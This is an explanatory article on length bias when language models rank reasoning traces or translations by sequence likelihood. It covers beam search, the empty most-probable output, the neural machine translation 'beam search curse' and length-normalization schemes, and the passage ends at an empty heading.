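# Length bias when sequence likelihood is used to rank reasoning traces

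## How a language model scores a reasoning trace, and where length enters

A large language model is a program that computes the probability of each possible continuation of a text. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer a question. Because developers usually run the model with some randomness, twenty attempts at one question yield twenty different traces, some ending in the right answer and some not. A system that returns a single answer needs a rule for choosing among them. One rule uses the probability that the model assigned to each trace. This takes little extra computation because the model calculates that probability as it writes.

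The probability a language model assigns to a trace is a product with one factor for each piece of text. A longer trace has more factors below one, so its probability tends to be lower regardless of its content. A score has length bias if it systematically favors shorter or longer outputs beyond what their quality justifies. Dividing the score by length is the obvious correction, but it can introduce another bias. Machine translation researchers encountered the bias toward short outputs a decade ago, when wider searches for the most probable translation returned shorter and worse translations. The same arithmetic applies to reasoning traces that run to thousands of words.

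### From next-token probabilities to a score

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A typical vocabulary holds ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). At each step, the model takes the prompt and everything written so far and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, often by a random draw, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

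The chain rule of probability turns these single steps into a probability for the whole text by multiplying together the probability of each token given the ones before it. Neubig (2017), in *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models*, uses the sentence "she went home" as an example. Its probability is that of "she" at the start, times that of "went" after "she", times that of "home" after "she went", times that of a special end-of-sequence token after all three words. At each position, the model draws either this token, which ends the output, or another token, which continues it, so the length is not set in advance. Operators usually add a hard limit, and a trace that hits the limit breaks off without its end token.

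Multiplying hundreds of small numbers soon gives a result too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, so software adds logarithms instead. With natural logarithms, a token of probability 0.74 contributes about −0.30, and a token the model was certain of contributes 0. For a prompt x and a trace of T tokens y₁ … y_T, the last being the end-of-sequence token, the summed log-likelihood is

S = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)

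No term in this sum can be positive. Every extra token lowers S or, at best, leaves it where it was.

The average log-likelihood is S / T. Perplexity is the exponential of its negative, exp(−S / T), so ranking traces by lowest perplexity gives the same order as ranking them by highest average. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain at each token as it would be about a fair coin toss. S is the logarithm of a probability, but dividing it by T gives a score that is not. *MARS* (2024), a paper on scoring a model's uncertainty, points out that length-normalised scores do not form a probability distribution. The trace with the highest average is therefore not, strictly speaking, "the most probable trace".

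### Beam search, best-of-N and majority vote

Beam search builds an output token by token while keeping several candidates alive. With a beam width k of 2 it goes like this:

1. Score every possible first token and keep the best two.
2. Extend both by every token in the vocabulary, compute the summed log-likelihood of each extended candidate, and again keep the best two.
3. Set aside any candidate that ends in the end-of-sequence token. Stop once enough candidates have finished, and return the finished one with the highest score.

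With k = 1 this becomes greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Unfinished candidates at the same step all have the same number of tokens, so length plays no part in comparing them. It enters when a finished candidate competes with longer ones. Neubig notes that a wider beam is better at finding short, high-scoring sentences, which makes the length bias worse. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*, give widths of 2 to 5 as usually sufficient and add that random sampling is now more common for open-ended text. The name can also hide a difference in scoring. The version of beam search in vLLM, a software library for running models, normalises for length, as Zenn and Geiping (2026) mention in *When are likely answers right?*

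Best-of-N is simpler. It draws N complete outputs, scores each one and keeps the one with the highest score. Any score can be used, including a separate model's grade. Zenn and Geiping use the model's own sequence probability, with N at 8, 16 and 32, and observe that as N grows without limit, the procedure returns the mode, which is the most probable output under the model. In best-of-N, length affects the choice among finished traces through the score used to rank them.

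Majority vote, or self-consistency, also draws many traces but returns the most frequent final answer. The rationale, as Althoubi (2026) states it in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, is that an uncertain model will scatter its answers, so agreement is evidence of correctness. The plain vote ignores likelihood, so token counts cannot distort it through the arithmetic above, although a trace that reaches the length limit before giving an answer adds no vote. The vote can still fail because wrong answers can agree too. Althoubi switched the reasoning mode of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on and off, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, the rate was 0.379 without reasoning and 0.509 with it.

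### Two traces, two winners

Suppose a model has written two traces for the same question.

| | Tokens | Average log-likelihood | Summed log-likelihood | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A | 200 | −0.30 | −60 | 1.35 |
| Trace B | 400 | −0.20 | −80 | 1.22 |

A ranks higher by sum, and B ranks higher by average. The sums differ by 20 in natural logarithms, which makes A about 485 million times as probable as B. To rank higher by sum, B would need an average above −0.15, because A's sum of −60 spread over B's 400 tokens is −0.15. In general, a trace twice as long as another has the higher sum only if its average negative log probability per token is less than half the other's.

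A trace's total log-probability is its length in tokens times its average log-probability per token, so ranking by the total depends on which of these varies more, proportionally, among the candidates. If lengths differ by a factor of two while averages differ by 10 percent, ranking by the total is close to ranking the traces from shortest to longest.

Inserting 200 easily predicted tokens into trace A, at −0.10 each, would produce trace B if the original tokens kept their probabilities. The sum would fall from −60 to −80, and the average would rise from −0.30 to −0.20. The inserted text might restate the question three times, or it might be a careful check that catches an arithmetic mistake. Both would change the sum and the average by the same amounts, so neither number can be used to tell which was inserted.

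### Why the most probable output can be empty

A model's most probable output can be absurdly short even if the model has learned nothing wrong. A toy model shows why. At each step it stops with probability 0.1. Otherwise it writes one of ten equally likely words, so each word has probability 0.09.

The empty output has probability 0.1. A particular one-word output has probability 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.009, and each further word multiplies the probability by 0.09 again. The empty output is therefore the mode, yet nine draws in ten are not empty, and the mean length is nine words. The model is behaving as specified. Outputs of exactly nine words together make up about 3.9% of draws, but that probability is split among a billion different outputs, so each is about 2.6 billion times less likely than the empty output.

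Selecting the sample with the highest summed log-likelihood makes an empty output much more common. A single draw from the toy model is empty 10% of the time. If we draw 32 samples and select one this way, the result is empty whenever at least one of the 32 is, which happens about 97% of the time.

When the toy model's scores are divided by length, the ranking depends on whether the stop symbol counts as a token. If it does, the empty output still scores higher, averaging −2.30 against −2.40 for a nine-word output. Neubig's formula includes the stop symbol in the sum but not in the length, which leaves the empty output without a defined score and makes longer outputs always beat shorter ones. The choice can reverse the ranking of very short outputs but hardly matters for a trace of several hundred tokens. The toy model also shows why the averages can't be treated as log-probabilities of whole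 outputs. With the stop symbol counted, the exponentials of the averages for the empty output and the ten one-word outputs already add up to 1.05, while probabilities can't sum to more than 1.

The most probable output can be unlike an ordinary sample even when every output has the same length. Aboulalaâ gives the example of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but it occurs only about once in 38,000 attempts, because nearly all the probability belongs to sequences with roughly ten tails. Information theorists call such sequences the typical set. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of text generation methods, cites an analysis in which searches for the most probable output often found one outside this set.

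Bad examples in real training data can also make the mode short. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, imagine a model trained perfectly on data in which some examples have been replaced with one of ten bad outputs. If a sentence has 20 equally good translations, a good one remains the mode until a third of the data is bad. If a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, a bad output becomes the mode at a contamination rate of about 8 in 10³⁰. At that rate, sampling from the model would almost never produce a bad output.

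They also ran exact searches on real models. For LLaMA-7B, a 2023 base model with no training in following instructions, the most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. For two versions fine-tuned on full responses, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. The most probable response was empty more often for prompts that called for longer responses, even though the probability of an empty response did not rise with length. This fits the counting argument that as length grows, there are more good responses and each gets a smaller share of the probability. In translation, *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) found that sampling rarely produces empty translations. Most inputs produced none in 1,000 draws, and the rest produced 1.2 on average.

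An empty or overly short mode is weak evidence of a modelling fault. Actual models may still have faults, and Yoshida and colleagues say that current models do not fit their data perfectly.

### When a link between length and score is a bias

Lower scores for longer traces may be justified, because hard problems need more steps and produce more mistakes. On one of Althoubi's benchmarks, trace length alone separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.965. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one; 0.5 is guessing.) A score therefore has a length bias only if it changes with length more than quality does, or in a different direction.

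Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, fitted one line to score against length and another to quality against length. On German-to-English translation with Llama 3.1 8B, uncertainty measured by the summed score rose with length, with a slope of 0.445 on a normalised scale. Perplexity, which is based on the average score per token, fell, with a slope of −0.076. Translation quality, on a standard automatic metric, had a slope of −0.027, which was not statistically different from zero. Both scores therefore changed with length when quality did not detectably change. The sum was biased towards short outputs, and perplexity was biased less strongly towards long ones.

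On arithmetic word problems, by contrast, accuracy itself fell with length, at a slope of −0.277, so at least part of the sum's tilt toward shorter answers was justified. When the same researchers replaced each score's length trend with the trend in quality, the sum ranked answers to the word problems no better than before, but perplexity ranked them better.

Those lines run across different questions, but choosing a trace means comparing attempts at the *same* question. A score might only separate easy questions from hard ones. Consistent with this, Zenn and Geiping find that sequence probability often tracks correctness across the prompts of a benchmark, but that the correlations among responses to a single prompt centre on zero. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) deals with the problem by generating 16 traces per question and subtracting the question's mean from each trace's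 length and correctness before correlating them. Questions whose traces are all right or all wrong drop out of the analysis.

Comparing answers within a question still does not isolate a length bias, because quality can vary with length there too. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had language models mark exam answers against a rubric. Within a question, longer answers got higher marks, with correlations of +0.6 to +0.7, but Lin found no advantage for length when comparing the writers with one another. An answer that covers more of the required points deserves higher marks and will usually be longer.

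Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that when a score and the measure of correctness share a bias, the evaluation of the score is systematically wrong. In their tests, output length alone appeared to be a competitive predictor of correctness when answers were graded by word overlap, but it ranked last when they were graded by a language model. For problems with a definite answer, exact matching of the final answer avoids most of this bias.

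A convincing demonstration of length bias would hold the quality of the traces as constant as possible. A researcher could take several traces for one question that all reach the correct answer, check whether the score still ranks the shorter ones first, and then repeat the test with traces that all reach the same wrong answer. Another test is to add text that contributes nothing to the argument and score the trace again. The added tokens will lower the summed score unless they make later tokens easier to predict. The average score will rise if the filler is more predictable than the rest of the trace and fall if it is less predictable. Measuring how much harm the bias does requires sets that mix right and wrong traces of various lengths, and a count of how often the bias causes a wrong trace to rank first.

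## Machine translation: why wider search gave shorter translations

In the mid-2010s, neural networks replaced the older statistical systems in machine translation, a change that Stahlberg (2019) describes in *Neural Machine Translation* as sudden and radical. A single network now translated the source sentence directly, where earlier systems had combined many separately engineered parts. The neural systems kept beam search, but it no longer worked well with wide beams. Statistical systems had worked well with beams of 100 to 500 partial translations. In neural systems, widening the beam past five or ten made the translations worse, even though the search found outputs with higher model probability. Yang, Huang and Ma (2018) named this problem in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*. By then, developers were working around it by using narrow beams, with a beam of 3 in Google's translation system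 and 5 in Facebook's.

### First reports, 2016 and 2017

Sountsov and Sarawagi (2016) gave an early explanation in *Length bias in Encoder Decoder Models and a Case for Global Conditioning*, drawing on work in chat rather than translation. They had built a system at Google that suggested replies to messages. Even after training on billions of examples, the system made suggestions that were too short, and its accuracy sometimes fell as the beam widened.

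They traced this to the way training works. Take a message with a correct reply of several tokens and a wrong reply of one token. The correct reply ranks first only if its summed log-likelihood is higher, and the difference has two parts:

log p(correct) − log p(wrong) = m_L + m_R

Here m_L is the correct reply's lead at the first token, where the two replies diverge, and m_R is the sum of the log-probabilities of its remaining tokens. Training increases m_L, but this effect weakens quickly once m_L is positive, and regularization (a penalty on large parameters) keeps m_L from growing much further. m_R is always negative and decreases with every token. A long correct reply can therefore rank lower overall even though the model ranks its first token higher. This problem is worse for messages with many good answers. After "How are you?", for example, replies such as "I am good" and "I am great"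 share the probability that follows "I am".

Sountsov and Sarawagi checked the argument on artificial data. The most common long sequence made up 54% of the examples, whatever its length, and a one-token sequence made up 40%, so a correct model should always rank the long one first. The trained model did so without regularization, but with a moderate regularization penalty it failed once the long sequence exceeded two tokens.

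In tests on real conversations from Reddit and from film and television subtitles, the correct reply sometimes scored higher than the system's wrong prediction at the first token where the two differed, but still had the lower total score. This happened in 27% of the Reddit errors and 21% of the subtitle errors. Widening the beam helped when the correct reply was short. When it was longer than four tokens, accuracy dropped at beams wider than 1 on Reddit and wider than 5 on the subtitles. Better search would not have fixed the problem, because in more than 98% of the errors the model scored the correct reply below the wrong one. However, the task was to choose short replies from a fixed list of 100,000, which is quite different from translating a newspaper.

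Koehn and Knowles (2017) drew the translation field's attention to the problem in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, where it is the sixth challenge. They ran the University of Edinburgh's 2016 systems on eight language pairs at a range of beam widths. The best width varied from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian, and wider beams gave worse translations in almost every case. They attributed this mainly to shorter translations. Dividing scores by length helped somewhat, but quality still dropped at the widest beams.

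### How much of the loss was missing text

BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality in these papers, compares a system's output with a human reference translation. It computes the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, and does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. These four precisions, p₁ to p₄, say nothing about what the output leaves out, so BLEU multiplies their geometric mean by a brevity penalty:

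BLEU = BP × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4), where BP = min(1, e^(1 − 1/r))

The length ratio r is the length of the output divided by the length of the reference. Output that is the same length as the reference receives no penalty. At a ratio of 0.90, the penalty multiplies the score by 0.89, and at 0.31 by only 0.11. Papers usually report the resulting score on a scale of 0 to 100.

In *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, Murray and Chiang (2018) widened the beam of a Russian–English system, trained on about a million sentences, well beyond what most researchers had tried.

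| Beam width | BLEU | METEOR | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.9 | 30.9 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 23.8 | 30.0 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 23.3 | 29.4 | 0.84 |
| 150 | 22.5 | 28.8 | 0.81 |
| 1000 | 3.7 | 12.8 | 0.31 |

At a beam size of 1000, 37.3% of the outputs were empty. Missing text accounts for the whole fall in BLEU, because without the brevity penalty the score rises from about 28 at beam 10 to about 34 at beam 1000. The words the system did write matched the reference at least as well as at beam 10, perhaps because more of them came from short, easy sentences.

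METEOR, a second measure that also counts how much of the reference the output covers, fell by more than half, which suggests the curse is not just a quirk of BLEU. Yang and colleagues argue that a translation only 75% as long as the reference must have left something out.

Other results from Murray and Chiang also suggest that length was the problem. Increasing the beam from 10 to 1000 lowered BLEU by less than 2 points on sentences of up to ten words, compared with 21 points on the full test set. Their English–French system's output was slightly too long at beam 10, with a length ratio of 1.03. Its BLEU rose a little at beams of 50 and 100, as the ratio came down to 1.00, and dropped only once the output became too short. The French–English system started at a ratio of 0.94 and lost more than ten BLEU points by beam 200. When Murray and Chiang added a fixed reward for each word, the Russian–English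 system scored 25.7 at beam 1000. For these systems, there is strong evidence that short output caused nearly all of the drop in BLEU.

### Label bias and the budget set by the stop token

Murray and Chiang attribute the short outputs to label bias. In a model that generates one token at a time, the probabilities of all continuations of a given prefix must add up to one. If the model gives a prefix too much probability, it cannot correct the mistake later, because the continuations must divide all of that probability among themselves.

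Their example is a toy system that translates the French "un hélicoptère" word by word, without looking ahead. When it translates "un", it has no way to tell whether the English should be "a" or "an". Suppose it gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and "an" 0.4. It has four possible translations for the next word, "hélicoptère" (helicopter, chopper, whirlybird and autogyro). Three of them can follow "a", and if they split its probability equally, each gets 0.2. Only "autogyro" can follow "an", so it gets the full 0.4, which makes "an autogyro" the most probable translation. Greedy search avoids this error because it drops "an" at the first step, but a beam of 2 keeps both beginnings and returns "an autogyro".

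The end-of-sequence token is an extreme case of this. Nothing follows it, so a translation that stops has no more factors to multiply in, while a longer one does. The longer translation can therefore outrank one that stops at a given step only if the total score of its remaining tokens stays above the stop token's score at that step.

In one of Murray and Chiang's examples, the sentence is "The British women won Olympic gold in pairs rowing", and the empty translation has a log-probability of −10.1, or a probability of about 1 in 24,000. The stop token ranked only 622nd among the possible first tokens, but the correct translation's score had fallen below −10.1 by the third step. With twelve word pieces and a stop token, the correct translation would have needed an average probability of about 46% per token to match the empty one. A beam of 10 discards the empty translation at the first step,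 but a beam of 1000 keeps it, and it then outscores every longer candidate.

Researchers disagree about whether "label bias" is the right name. Sountsov and Sarawagi had already argued that label bias arises only in models that commit to outputs before receiving the whole input, as the toy system does. A neural translation system reads the full source sentence before writing its first word, and because the chain rule is exact, it could in principle represent the correct probabilities. Murray and Chiang accept that their systems receive the whole source, but they claim that such a model can still assign the wrong probability to the beginning of a translation, and that it should do so more often with less training data.

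Their results only partly support that prediction. With half the Russian–English training data, the loss from widening the beam from 10 to 150 grew from 2.4 BLEU to 3.6, but with a tenth of the data it shrank to 1.9. The budget argument doesn't depend on whether the prediction holds. It assumes only that good translations are long and that their tokens are uncertain.

Yang and colleagues reached a similar explanation in parallel by examining the search in a Chinese–English system whose BLEU declined at beams wider than 3. As they widened the beam, the first, second and third stop tokens appeared at earlier positions because the search was considering more candidates. The shorter candidates then outscored the longer ones. For one source sentence, this advantage was clear among the 242 finished translations produced by a beam of 80.

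Older statistical systems avoided this problem, even though their probabilities also favored short output. Their designers offset this with a reward for each word, and the systems stopped only after covering the whole source sentence. A neural system stops whenever it writes the stop token, however much of the source remains untranslated.

### Exact search in 2019

A beam of 1000 is still an approximation, so these experiments could not show what the models' most probable translations were. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to compute them. Listing every candidate is hopeless: a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more translations of up to 20 tokens than there are atoms in the observable universe. But since adding a token can only lower the summed log-likelihood, most candidates can be skipped. The method goes as follows:

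1. Run ordinary beam search and record the score of the translation it returns.
2. Explore the possible translations one branch at a time, trying the stop token first at each step.
3. Abandon a branch as soon as its score falls below the best finished translation found so far.
4. Whenever a better finished translation appears, raise the bar to its score. When no branches are left, the current best is the mode.

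They applied this to an English–German system and a test set of 2,169 sentences. They count a sentence as a search error if the search misses the model's best-scoring translation.

| Search | Empty translations | Search errors | Length ratio | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.0% | 73.6% | 1.02 | 29.3 |
| Beam of 10 | 0.0% | 57.7% | 1.00 | 30.3 |
| Exact | 51.8% | 0.0% | 0.06 | 2.1 |

The best-scoring translation was empty for more than half of the sentences, and for almost all source sentences of more than 40 tokens. Other network designs had the same fault to different degrees. The share of sentences whose best-scoring translation was empty was 47.7% for an older recurrent network and 25.8% for a larger, highly tuned version of the main system.

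The table also shows why nobody had seen the full extent of the problem. A beam of 10 returned no empty translations, so it made a search error on each of the 51.8% of sentences with an empty mode. These sentences account for about nine in ten of its search errors. Beam search missed the empty translations because it compares candidates step by step and keeps only the highest-scoring ones. At the first step, it compares the stop token with ordinary first words, whose scores do not yet include the log-probabilities of later words, and the stop token ranks too low to be kept. The good translation's total score falls below that of the empty one only after the search has discarded the empty one.

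Developers who looked only at small-beam output saw good translations and had no reason to doubt the model's scores. Even a beam of 100, which took ten times as much computation as a beam of 10, missed the best-scoring translation for 53.6% of sentences. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded, with some dismay, that neural translation needed "just the right amount of beam search errors".

Ruling out empty output did not solve the problem. When the researchers required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source, exact search returned many that were 30% to 50% as long as the source. Fixing the length worked much better. Exact search scored 37.0 BLEU, the same as beam search, when it had to match the length of the beam-10 output, and 37.9 when it had to match the length of the reference. So the most probable translation of the right length was good, and the problem came from comparing translations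 of different lengths. This test covers only 48.3% of the sentences because the researchers gave up on any that took more than a day, and those were probably the long ones.

*Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) extends exact search to the ten best-scoring translations of a sentence. In one example, the empty translation ranked first and the best translation ranked tenth. Two of the outputs in between were much shorter than the rest, but some of the others were longer and still worse than the tenth, so length was not the only fault in that ranking.

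### Copied sentences and unlikely beginnings

Wider beams can also lower translation quality without shortening the output. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, scored translations by their average log-likelihood, which removes most of the advantage of short output, and still found lower BLEU at a beam of 200 than at 5. The cause was in the training data, where between 1.1% and 2.0% of the "translations" in two standard datasets were largely copies of the source sentence. The English–French system copied the source in 2.6% of its outputs with greedy search and in 3.5% with a beam of 20.

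To test whether the copies were responsible, they took a clean English–German dataset and replaced some of the translations with copies. Replacing 1% lowered BLEU by 3.3 points at a beam width of 20. Replacing 10% cut BLEU by more than half at every beam width above 1. Without the added copies, BLEU rose as the beam widened.

The model gave the first word of a copy of the source sentence a low probability, about equal to the rate of copies in its training data. But after three tokens it gave each next word a probability near 1, since the rest of a copy is easy to predict. Suppose a copy starts with a token of probability 0.02 and continues with 24 tokens at 0.95 each. Its log probabilities sum to about −5.1. A real translation of the same length, at 0.75 per token, has a sum of −7.2 and is about eight times less probable. A narrow beam drops the copy at the first token, while a wide one keeps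 it long enough for its sum to overtake the translation's. Dividing by length does not change the order, because the two outputs are equally long.

Yang and colleagues objected that copies appear only in datasets of European languages, while the curse also affected their Chinese–English system. Copies are therefore not the general cause, but the controlled experiment leaves little doubt that they are one cause where the data contains them.

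Cohen and Beck (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, proposed a broader pattern that covers both kinds of failure. Across three tasks, wider beams returned more sequences that began with very improbable tokens and continued with probable ones. These sequences tended to score worse on quality than less probable sequences without the pattern. When Cohen and Beck stopped the search from choosing tokens far less probable than the best one available, wider beams no longer reduced quality.

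The empty translation fits this description because it consists of one improbable token, after which nothing remains to be predicted. "An autogyro" fits it too. On this view, short output is the most common result of a more general weakness, in which a likely continuation makes up for an unlikely start.

### Whether the most probable translation is the right target

Most of these explanations attribute the problem to the model or its training. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020), Eikema and Aziz attributed it to the goal of the search, which in MAP decoding is to find the mode, the single most probable output. They argued that in translation the mode is not representative of what a model has learned, so a bad mode is poor evidence of a bad model.

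They trained systems to translate between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali, in both directions, and compared human references, beam search output, and random samples drawn from the model token by token. The samples were reasonably close in length to the references, while beam search output was shorter in almost every case. The search for high probability therefore produced the short translations, rather than a tendency the models had learned.

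Their samples also show how little probability any one translation has. On news text, 1,000 sampled English–German translations of a sentence covered an average of 7% to 9% of the model's probability. For Sinhala and Nepali, on text unlike the training data, they covered less than 1%, and the beam search output appeared among the 1,000 samples for only 5% to 8% of sentences. When probability is spread over so many translations, an empty string can be the most probable output and still almost never be sampled, as in the toy model whose outputs averaged nine words.

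As an alternative, they tried minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws a set of samples and returns the one most similar on average to the rest. An empty sample resembles none of the others, so it is almost never chosen. With 30 samples, this method averaged a METEOR score of 26.0 on the Sinhala and Nepali test sets, compared with 24.3 for beam search. On German it scored lower than beam search, 34.4 compared with 37.1.

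The argument is convincing about the mode, but it doesn't show that the models fit the data well. A single random sample on the German test sets scored only 23.6, far below beam search. Ott and colleagues had direct evidence of a poor fit. Two human translations of the same English sentence into French had an average BLEU of 44.5 against each other, while two samples from the model had only 28.6. The models were spreading their probability over too many different sentences. That lowers the probability of each good translation, so an empty or copied output needs less probability to outrank it. The models also gave empty translations a probability above zero, which a model of translators who always finish the job would not do. The larger system in Stahlberg and Byrne's tests had half the share of empty modes, which suggests that better models reduce the problem.

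### Beam width in translation by large language models

Recent work mostly repeats the old advice. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) still lists the beam search curse as a limitation of beam search, citing papers from 2017 and 2019. Xiao and Zhu recommend small beams for language models in general because the gains from wider ones often diminish, which is a weaker claim than saying that quality falls.

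Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) ran the most extensive recent test in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*. They used beams of 1, 3, 5 and 7, and left out wider ones because of the earlier findings. When they translated from English into 124 languages with NLLB-200, a dedicated translation network, roughly half of the languages benefited from the beam of 7. A fixed beam of 5 is therefore too narrow for many languages, at least when quality is measured by counting overlapping strings of characters.

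The results also show that wider search affected probability and quality differently. Across 364 language pairs, the amount of web text in the target language, its grammar and a few similar factors explained 53% of the variation in how much a beam of 7 raised the output's probability, but only 9% of the variation in how much it raised quality.

Hirak and colleagues also tested Tower+, a large language model with extra training for translation. For this model, they report how much the wider beam raised the probability of the output, but not its effect on quality. The probability rose more for languages that Tower+ does not officially support. *Salute the Classic* (2024) measures quality for a language model fine-tuned on 100,000 translated sentences. On German–English news and other text, wider beams brought the wording closer to the reference and hardly changed how well the meaning matched.

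Neither result shows the old collapse or rules it out for large language models. The Russian–English system lost only about one BLEU point between beam widths of 10 and 50, and it collapsed somewhere between 150 and 1000, far beyond the widths Hirak and colleagues tried. Exact searches by Yoshida and colleagues found far fewer empty modes in fine-tuned models than in a base model, which suggests that further training reduces the problem without eliminating it.

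Translation is also a favorable case for beam search, because the source sentence gives a good idea of how long the output should be. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, recommends beam search for tasks with a fairly predictable output length, such as translation and summarization, and advises against it where the right length can vary widely.

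## Machine translation: the corrections for length and what each assumes

Most developers of translation systems kept beam search and changed the score used to rank finished candidates. In the formulas for these corrections, S is a candidate's summed log-likelihood and T is its length in tokens. Each formula offsets the drop in S from extra tokens, but the formulas make different assumptions about how long a good translation should be.

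### Dividing by length

The simplest correction, length normalization, ranks candidates by the average log-likelihood:

score = S / T

Length normalization divides a translation's log-probability by its number of tokens, T. Murray and Chiang trace its use in translation to earlier work on recognizing chords in audio recordings. *Neural Text Generation* (2017) points out that this is the same as ranking by the T-th root of the probability, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. An extra token raises the score if it is more probable than that mean and lowers it if it is less probable. The method assumes that good translations have about the same average log-probability per token whatever their length, and it does not estimate how long a translation should be. It became popular because it has no parameters to tune, though Murray and Chiang found it strange to change the model's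 score without a matching change in training.

Google's engineers started with plain division and then found that a weaker version worked better. They divided by T to the power α, usually with α between 0.6 and 0.7. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) gives the formula they finally adopted:

score = S / lp + cp, where lp = (5 + T)^α / 6^α

An α of 0 leaves S unchanged, and an α of 1 is close to plain division by length, with the added 5 softening the effect on very short outputs. For longer outputs, doubling the length multiplies the divisor by about 2^α. At α = 0.2, Google's usual setting, a candidate twice as long as another can therefore have a sum up to about 15% further below zero and still rank above it. The theory doesn't determine α, so developers must tune it on held-out data. When Murray and Chiang tried to learn α automatically, it grew towards infinity.

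The second term, cp, is a coverage penalty. Google's network spread a total attention weight of 1 over the source words for each word it produced. The penalty adds up the weight each source word received, caps that total at 1 and takes its logarithm. It then sums the logarithms over the source words and multiplies by a constant β. A source word that received a total weight of 1 or more doesn't change the score. With β = 0.2, a word that received only 0.1 lowers the score by 0.46.

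On English–French development data, BLEU was 30.3 without either correction. The length term alone raised it to 31.2 at best, and the coverage penalty alone raised it to 31.4. Adding the length term to the coverage penalty brought no further gain, and with both α and β at 1, BLEU fell to 27.2. The coverage penalty, which checks for missing content, worked at least as well as the length term. But Stahlberg notes that coverage penalties are hard to apply to newer designs such as the Transformer, which have many attention modules.

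Google also trained some models further with a reward based on translation quality. For these models, the two corrections together added only 0.2 BLEU. The engineers said this was because the extra training had already taught the models to translate the whole sentence.

### A reward for each word

Several neural systems took over the constant reward per word from the older statistical systems:

score = S + γT

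Adding a reward of γ for each token is equivalent to multiplying every token's probability by e^γ, so a token raises the score if its log-probability is above −γ. Murray and Chiang found γ = 0.716 for their Russian–English system at a beam size of 10. At that value, any token with a probability above 0.49 raises the score.

They tuned γ with a rule like that of the perceptron, an early learning algorithm:

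1. Train the translation model and freeze it.
2. Set γ to 0.2 and translate about 1,000 held-out sentences at the intended beam width.
3. Raise γ if the outputs are shorter than the reference translations, and lower it if they are longer, in proportion to the difference.
4. Repeat until γ changes by less than 0.03, or for at most 25 rounds.

Step 3 follows from the gradient of the training loss with respect to γ, which is the expected output length minus the reference length. Murray and Chiang replaced the expected length with the length of the top-scoring output. The rule therefore makes output lengths match reference lengths on average, whether or not the words are right. For the German–English system, tuning took seven minutes with a beam size of 10 and almost 18 hours with a beam size of 75.

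A reward tuned for one system may not suit another. With a beam of 10, the best reward γ was 1.20 for French–English and 0.353 for English–French, although the two systems had the same design and training data. Adding a token raised the score if its probability was above 0.30 in the first system, but above 0.70 in the second. The best value also changed with beam width and the amount of training data. On German–English, varying γ from 0 to 1.2 changed BLEU by more than five points.

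The total reward also has no upper limit. If a model starts repeating a phrase and predicts each token with probability 0.9, then at γ = 0.7 every repeated token adds about 0.6 to the score, for as long as the search allows. Length normalization also favors such repetition, but repetition cannot raise the average above −0.105, the log-probability of each repeated token.

### Rewards tied to an expected length

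Huang, Zhao and Ma (2018), in *When to Finish?*, stopped paying the reward once a translation reached an expected length L:

score = S + r × min(T, L)

L is the source length times a fixed ratio measured on development data, which was 1.27 for Chinese to English. Tokens beyond L add no reward but still lower S. With this bound, the size of the reward had little effect on development-set BLEU, which stayed between 34.6 and 34.7 for values of r from 1 to 1.5, with the best beam width chosen for each. Test-set BLEU was 30.61 with the bounded reward, 30.37 with an unbounded one and 30.11 with length normalization.

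A fixed ratio is the same for terse and wordy sentences. Yang and colleagues instead trained a small neural network to predict the ratio for each sentence from the translation model's internal representation of the source. They used the predicted L in two new scores that have no reward to tune.

The first, the adaptive reward, replaces r with a value computed during the search. At each step up to length L, the reward is the average negative log-probability of the tokens just added to the candidates in the beam. It cancels the log-probability of a token that is as predictable as the average in the beam, and it is larger at steps where the next token is hard to predict for all the candidates. One drawback is that the same translation can get a different score when the other candidates in the beam are different. The reward also has no direct meaning outside beam search.

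The second, BP-Norm, combines length normalization with the brevity penalty from BLEU:

score = S / T + min(0, 1 − L / T)

The second term is the logarithm of the brevity penalty, with the predicted length in place of the reference length. The exponential of the whole score is the brevity penalty times the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which has the same form as BLEU. Yang and colleagues recommend BP-Norm because it is the simplest of their methods and works as well as the others. However, it does not penalize excess length and depends heavily on L.

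Neubig describes an earlier approach that adds the log-probability of the output length given the source length to S. Developers can estimate this probability by counting how often each pair of lengths occurs in the training data. Unlike BP-Norm, this approach penalizes translations that are too long as well as too short. But S already includes the model's probability of ending the output at that point, so the method counts length twice.

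### One set of candidates, three winners

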